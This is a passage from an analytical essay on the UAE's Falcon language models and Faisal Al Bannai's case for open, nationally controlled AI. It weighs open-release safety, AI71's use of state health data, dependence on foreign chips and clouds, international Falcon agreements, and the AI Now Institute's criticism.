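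By November the K2 Team had listed 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 collections of code, logs from 58 training runs and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at different points in training. For the later stages of training, the team offers programs that can regenerate the data instead of the data itself. The models and about three-quarters of the data are under Apache 2.0. The rest of the data, a set of web and question-answering text, is under a licence that requires only credit.

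Al Bannai told Thomas that he opened Falcon so that more people would collaborate on building it. People who have only a model's parameters can adapt it to a new task or make it run on cheaper hardware, but they can't rebuild it with better data or trace a mistake to the text it came from. They also can't check whether the answers to a test were in the training material. K2 Horizon lets anyone with enough computing power do all of this. The university's models therefore meet Al Bannai's own standard of innovating together better than Falcon does.

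Falcon-Emirati may be less open than its predecessors. Al Bayan's report names only one way to use it, TII's own Falcon Chat service, and mentions no licence. If that is the only way, the model is effectively closed. But there may be other ways, because the report also says that developers will be able to build applications with the new models, and TII's *Falcon-Emirati* (2026) appeared on Hugging Face, where TII normally publishes its models' parameters. In his statement on the launch, Al Bannai said that owning such capabilities leaves the UAE free to develop them further and set its own priorities, but he did not argue for openness.

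ATRC also pledged $300 million to the Falcon Foundation, a body for supporting open-source AI. At the November 2024 summit, TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said that TII was continuing its work with the foundation, and its chief AI researcher, Hakim Hacid, said that the two organizations would hold more summits together. Neither TII's statement nor the Abu Dhabi Media Office's account of the event gives figures for how much of the $300 million the foundation has received or spent.

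### Whether open release is safe

A company that finds people misusing its closed model can block their accounts or change the model. TII can do neither once someone has downloaded Falcon. TII cannot see what they do with their copy, and they can retrain it to remove any safeguards. They can pass it on to others. TII's licences make the right to copy the models irrevocable.

Al Bannai's case is about who controls AI. He treats wide access as a good thing and, in the interviews and statements cited here, does not discuss misuse. The programme of the summit that TII hosted did include safety, ethics and governance, though. Philip Torr, an Oxford professor, spoke there about regulation and the possible drawbacks of open-source AI, and argued that in the long term its benefits outweigh its risks. Silicon Canals does not give his reasoning, so his conclusion is weak evidence by itself.

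TII's main written safeguard is its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 3, which forbids breaking the law, exploiting or harming "minors and/or living beings", spreading false information to hurt people, and defaming or harassing others. Under the licences, users judge whether a use is appropriate and bear the risk. The policy may influence a hospital or a bank, which has lawyers and something to lose, but it will do little to stop criminals, because TII would have to identify them before it could enforce the policy.

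The ban on using Falcon to harm living beings is also oddly broad for a model with military customers. Read literally, it could rule out some uses of TACTICA, the intelligence platform that EDGE built with Falcon. EDGE may have a separate agreement with TII, or both may read the ban more narrowly.

The best defence of TII's releases is probably that the models are small. A model with 7 or 10 billion parameters that transcribes speech or understands Emirati idioms gives a criminal little that other free models do not already offer. This defence would have been weaker for the large multimodal model that Al Bannai described in 2024, and it will weaken if small models keep improving. It also applies only to the current Falcon models, whereas Al Bannai's argument for openness sets no level of capability above which a developer should keep a model closed.

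## His case for national control of technology and data

Open models are free. Users can also run them on their own computers, which Al Bannai values as a form of control. When ATRC launched its company AI71 in November 2023, he said he wanted to "bring back control to the owner of the data", according to The National's *Abu Dhabi launches new AI company*. He seems to use "control" to mean that a country or company runs a model itself and keeps its own data. This is a fairly modest standard, because a country can meet it without training the model or making the chips.

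TII's staff talk about sovereignty more often than Al Bannai does, and they define it more strictly. Hakim Hacid, its chief AI researcher, told Alomar in *Why every Arab country is racing to build its own large language* that sovereignty involves owning "the entire stack", from data and infrastructure to training and deployment. Ray O. Johnson, whom Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond* calls TII's chief executive, described Abu Dhabi's AI research as "sovereign by design". In that article, Al Bannai spoke about transparency and access. He came closer to Hacid's view in October 2026, when he said that owning capabilities such as Falcon-Emirati leaves the UAE free to set its own priorities.

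Al Bannai also has a historical reason for thinking the UAE can do well in AI. He told TIME that in the early 2000s, when he was importing phones, it was "too early for us as a country to capture" the internet boom. He told Thomas that the UAE hadn't been ready for the first two generations of the web but was in a much better position for AI. He said a country's success now depends on how fast it can move and whether it has digital infrastructure, data and talent. The government has spent two decades digitising its work, so it already holds many records that a computer can read.

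These are real advantages for a government that wants to use AI. Two of them, speed and data, come partly from the concentration of power in the UAE, where few people need to agree on a decision and the state holds many records. Telecom Review's *Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council Launches New AI Company AI71* presented quick government decisions as a way for AI71 to avoid lengthy processes, but such processes can also give people a chance to object. Al Bannai's list doesn't mention chips, unless he counts them as infrastructure.

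### AI71

AI71's first three products were RAZI71 for medicine, LAW71 for law and ASK71 for education, and it later added MIRA71, a call-centre agent. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi launches new global AI company* reports that AI71 planned to train specialised models on selected data, including government datasets, and let clients run them on their own premises. AI71 aimed this offer at large companies and foreign governments that wanted to keep their data private.

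The company announced seven partners at its launch. World Wide Technology, an American firm, would help develop the systems for clients' premises, and Amazon Web Services would supply computing power. A client that used Amazon's machines would have less control than one that ran the systems on its own.

AI71's known users are government bodies. Two days after the launch, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2023) announced a pilot of Falcon on TAMM, its public services platform. In February 2024, AI71 agreed to bring RAZI71 to Abu Dhabi's Department of Health, according to ATRC's *New Synergy Promotes Collaboration, Boosts Healthcare Sector Impact via GenAI Solutions* (2024). ATRC (2024) also announced an agreement with the federal health ministry and the public provider Emirates Health Services. Both agreements were memoranda of understanding, which usually state an intention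 without committing anyone to buy. By September 2024, a version of Falcon was being introduced in the UAE's healthcare system, TIME reported.

AI71's work has since become more administrative, at least as the company describes it. RAZI71 was supposed to help doctors with diagnosis and treatment plans. In Computer Weekly's *Shaping the future of AI in the UAE* (2025), the AI71 executive Chiara Marcati talked instead about hospital billing, compliance paperwork and construction permits. She said these were "full-scale deployments" and not pilots, but she named no customers and gave no figures for the time saved. Billing is a sensible place to start because a billing error is much less dangerous than a wrong diagnosis.

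State ownership doesn't guarantee AI71 the state's business. In February 2026 the Department of Government Enablement (2026), one of the seven launch partners, chose Inception to build AI for procurement and staff management across Abu Dhabi's government. Inception belongs to G42, the emirate's largest AI company. The department may still use AI71 for other work, but it gave a rival a central part in its plan for an "AI-native government" by 2027.

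Middle East AI News wrote at the launch that the real test of AI71's global ambitions would be winning customers outside the UAE, but none of the accounts cited here mentions any.

### Who controls the data when the state holds it

"We can all scrape data from public sources," Al Bannai told TIME. "The real jewel is in the private data." He saw the UAE's willingness to use such data as an advantage, and planned to train closed models for government and business clients on records held by hospitals and state-backed industries. When AI71 launched, he promised that clients would control their data and that AI71 would have access to "the UAE's centralized datasets".

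These promises are compatible if a hospital adapts a model to its own records, on its own machines, for its own doctors, because the records never leave the hospital. They conflict if AI71 trains one model on the records of many hospitals and sells it to others, because each hospital has contributed to a product it doesn't control. Al Bannai's phrase about centralised datasets suggests he had something like the second arrangement in mind, though he may have meant only that the data was easy to access.

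Patients have little say in either arrangement. Al Bannai talks about developers, companies and countries controlling data, so the "owner" of a medical record is in practice the hospital or the state. A public hospital in Abu Dhabi, the department that regulates it and AI71 all belong to the same government. If the hospital gives AI71 its records, the state is on both sides of the deal, and "client control" does not protect a patient who objects.

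That protection would have to come from rules on anonymisation and consent. The launch announcement described AI71's data as anonymised but did not explain the method or whether patients would have a choice. Removing names is often not enough, because a rare diagnosis combined with an age and a district can identify someone.

A standard from Abu Dhabi's Department of Health sets minimum requirements for AI in the emirate's health system. It covers datasets as well as tools, and it applies to the department and to every licensed healthcare body that develops, buys or uses AI. A hospital that worked with AI71 would therefore have to comply. It is less clear whether the standard binds AI71 directly, since it is a software company. The department also has an agreement to use AI71's medical product, so it has an interest in the project it regulates.

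Contracts between AI71 and the hospitals would show whether records leave the hospital, who owns a model trained on them, and whether a patient can refuse, but an outsider would struggle to obtain these contracts. UAE law forbids sending government information to any organisation without a licence, as Al Khatib points out in *Beyond Techwashing*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry's power.

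### Foreign chips and clouds

Falcon does not meet Hacid's standard of owning the whole stack, because TII trained it on Amazon's cloud, as Amazon still advertises. Other Abu Dhabi projects also depend on American companies. The emirate's government is building what it calls a sovereign cloud with Microsoft and a G42 subsidiary, according to Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi Inks Landmark Multi-Year Deal With Microsoft, G42*. The partners in Stargate, a vast data centre complex in the emirate, include the chip designer NVIDIA, OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

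Defenders of open models reply that a country can be independent of a model's maker even if it buys hardware abroad. Joseph Tsai, chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, made this case at the 2026 World Governments Summit in Dubai. He said that a government can run an open model on its own infrastructure without any further involvement from the original developer (Dayanand, 2026, *AI is becoming a sovereignty decision for governments*). Tsai has an interest in the argument, since Alibaba releases open models and sells cloud services, but he is right that the developer need not be involved.

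He is only partly right about independence, because "your own infrastructure" still contains someone else's chips. Fast Company Middle East's *The GCC’s AI sovereignty debate is moving from data residency* notes that data can stay inside a country while someone abroad holds the encryption keys, manages access and decides how the system changes. A government that rents a "sovereign" cloud from a foreign company needs to know who does each of these things.

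An open model still greatly slows the harm a foreign supplier can do. The owner of a closed service can cut off a ministry in an afternoon. If the ministry has downloaded a model and bought its own chips, a foreign government can block further chip sales, but the existing machines will keep working, probably for several years, which gives the ministry time to find another supplier. It couldn't easily train a better model in the meantime, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one.

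TII's move to small models also helps with national control, because a country that needs only a few graphics cards is much harder to pressure than one that needs a data centre. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, Falcon 180B takes up about 360 gigabytes of memory, so it needs several data-centre chips. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card.

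Anyone building large models faces pressure over chip supply. Al Khatib reports that, after signals from the US government, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, announced that the company would move away from Chinese hardware to secure access to American chips. G42 is separate from ATRC, but both would have to buy advanced chips in the same market. So Al Bannai's claim holds for running a model but is much weaker for developing the next one. The best test would be whether TII could train a new Falcon entirely on machines it already owns, and how long those machines would last without new supplies.

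### The agreements with Serbia, Uzbekistan and São Paulo

ATRC signed agreements on Falcon with Serbia, Uzbekistan and the Brazilian state of São Paulo around the World Governments Summit of February 2024. TIME later wrote that all three had "bought into Al Bannai's open source vision". Al Bannai announced the São Paulo agreement as a model for international cooperation. Sources differ on who signed the Serbian agreement. The council's announcement on Business Wire (2024) names its director-general, Shahab Issa Abu Shahab, while the Government of Serbia's *Serbia, UAE sign memorandum of understanding in field of artificial intelligence* names Al Bannai.

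São Paulo agreed to "explore and drive the adoption" of Falcon and products based on it, and to urge local organisations to join the Falcon Foundation (ATRC, 2024). Uzbekistan made much the same commitments (ATRC, 2024), and Serbia agreed to support Falcon's adoption. ATRC offered technical expertise. In its announcements, it mentioned no price, no rules on where data would be kept and no help for the other governments in training their own models.

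Anyone could already download Falcon, so none of the three needed an agreement to use it. The deals gave them a relationship with its developer, and ATRC called the deals a step in "exporting Falcon's capability". That makes ATRC look like a new supplier, though its customers can leave without losing the model. The state of São Paulo also signed an agreement on public-security technology with EDGE, which Al Bannai chairs, according to Defesa Aérea & Naval's *Governo de São Paulo assina acordo de parceria com EDGE Group*.

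Serbia and Uzbekistan have since begun building their own models. Mihailo Jovanović signed the Falcon agreement as Serbia's technology minister. In April 2026, as head of the government's IT office, he signed an agreement with 11 institutions, including libraries, broadcasters and newspapers, to develop a Serbian language model. He wanted Serbia to "remain independent of foreign systems and technologies", according to UNDP's *Cooperation Protocol on the Development of a National Large Language Model* (2026). Serbia would train the model on its own supercomputers and keep the data in a national data centre. Tanjug (2026) reported that the work was still under way in July.

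Uzbekistan's Ministry of Digital Technologies, which had signed the Falcon agreement, was collecting Uzbek texts, images and anonymised medical scans for a national model by August 2025. Sarvar Sadullaev, a department head there, said foreign models could distort the country's history. He gave the example of the conqueror Amir Temur, who is seen as a hero in some countries and a villain in others, according to Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan to develop national AI language model to preserve cultural identity* (2025). Another official said a local model would let government bodies process confidential information while relying less on outside providers. Uzbekistan still relies on foreign hardware, and its president has announced a supercomputer cluster in partnership with NVIDIA.

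Neither country's announcement mentions Falcon. Either country may still adapt it, since developers often build national models on existing open ones. Both governments evidently agree with Al Bannai that a country should control its AI, but they don't seem to think that adopting Falcon is enough. To show that the agreements gave its partners control, ATRC would need to name public services in Belgrade, Tashkent or São Paulo that use Falcon and say whose machines they run on.

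### Whether free models can pay for themselves

Al Bannai expects closed products built on the free Falcon model to bring in the money, and at AI71's launch he promised to keep releasing Falcon openly. But AI71's competitors can also build on Falcon, or on a better free model, so AI71 has to earn its money from private data, good software or close relations with customers. This helps to explain why he calls private data the real jewel.

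The accounts cited here include no published revenue for AI71, but the company does have money to invest. It co-led a $60 million funding round for CNTXT AI, according to Middle East AI News' *CNTXT AI raises $60 million to deploy sovereign AI globally*. AI71 had made the same company its preferred partner for labelling training data in 2024, according to Zawya's *CNTXT partners with AI71 at GITEX Global 2024*. The investment doesn't show whether AI71's money came from customers or from the state.

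At the 2026 summit, Tsai suggested the best returns go to companies that combine models with cloud computing, because users of a free model still need computers to run it. On that view, Amazon, which offers Falcon through its Bedrock marketplace, may earn more from some Falcon users than ATRC does. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, on the same panel, thought the business model would move to governments, which can pay for AI as they pay for other infrastructure. ATRC already works this way, since Al Bannai was content for the government to gain reputation rather than money from Falcon. If the aim is instead for Falcon to cover its costs, AI71 would have to publish accounts that separate sales to the UAE government from sales to everyone else.

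### The AI Now Institute's criticism

In a 2024 essay, Al Khatib attacks the whole policy. She argues that national security is central to how the UAE designs and uses AI, and that talk of openness hides a monopoly run by companies close to the state. Her main example is G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is also the national security adviser. She adds that restrictions on trade unions, speech and the press leave workers and the public with few ways to challenge how the state uses AI.

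Some of her evidence about Falcon is wrong. She credits the model to G42, although TII built it, and she attributes a ban on shared hosting to the standard Apache licence, when TII wrote the ban into its own terms. These mistakes weaken her claim that G42 used Falcon for its own ends. They affect her point about security less, because Al Bannai's own posts link Falcon to the defence group EDGE and to the AI council that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs.

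Hacid gives the best available reply to Al Khatib's charge that the openness is an illusion. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the UAE Is Building a Different Model of AI Power*, he argues that open models let governments and companies use AI without giving up control of their data or infrastructure. He also thinks openness makes AI safer, because more people can test a model and find its faults. This answers a good part of the charge, because a developer in another country who has downloaded Falcon can run and study it without Abu Dhabi's permission, whatever TII's motives.

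Hacid's reply is much less convincing about power inside the UAE. Patients can't inspect a closed medical model, even if it was built on an open one. He cites the country's AI charter and bodies such as the AI council as oversight, but Al Bannai is a member of that council, so it is hardly an independent check on his projects. Al Khatib doesn't show that anyone has misused health records or Falcon. Evidence that hospital records had passed to security agencies would strongly support her argument. It would be weakened by a documented case in which a hospital or patient refused to share records with AI71 and the government accepted the refusal.
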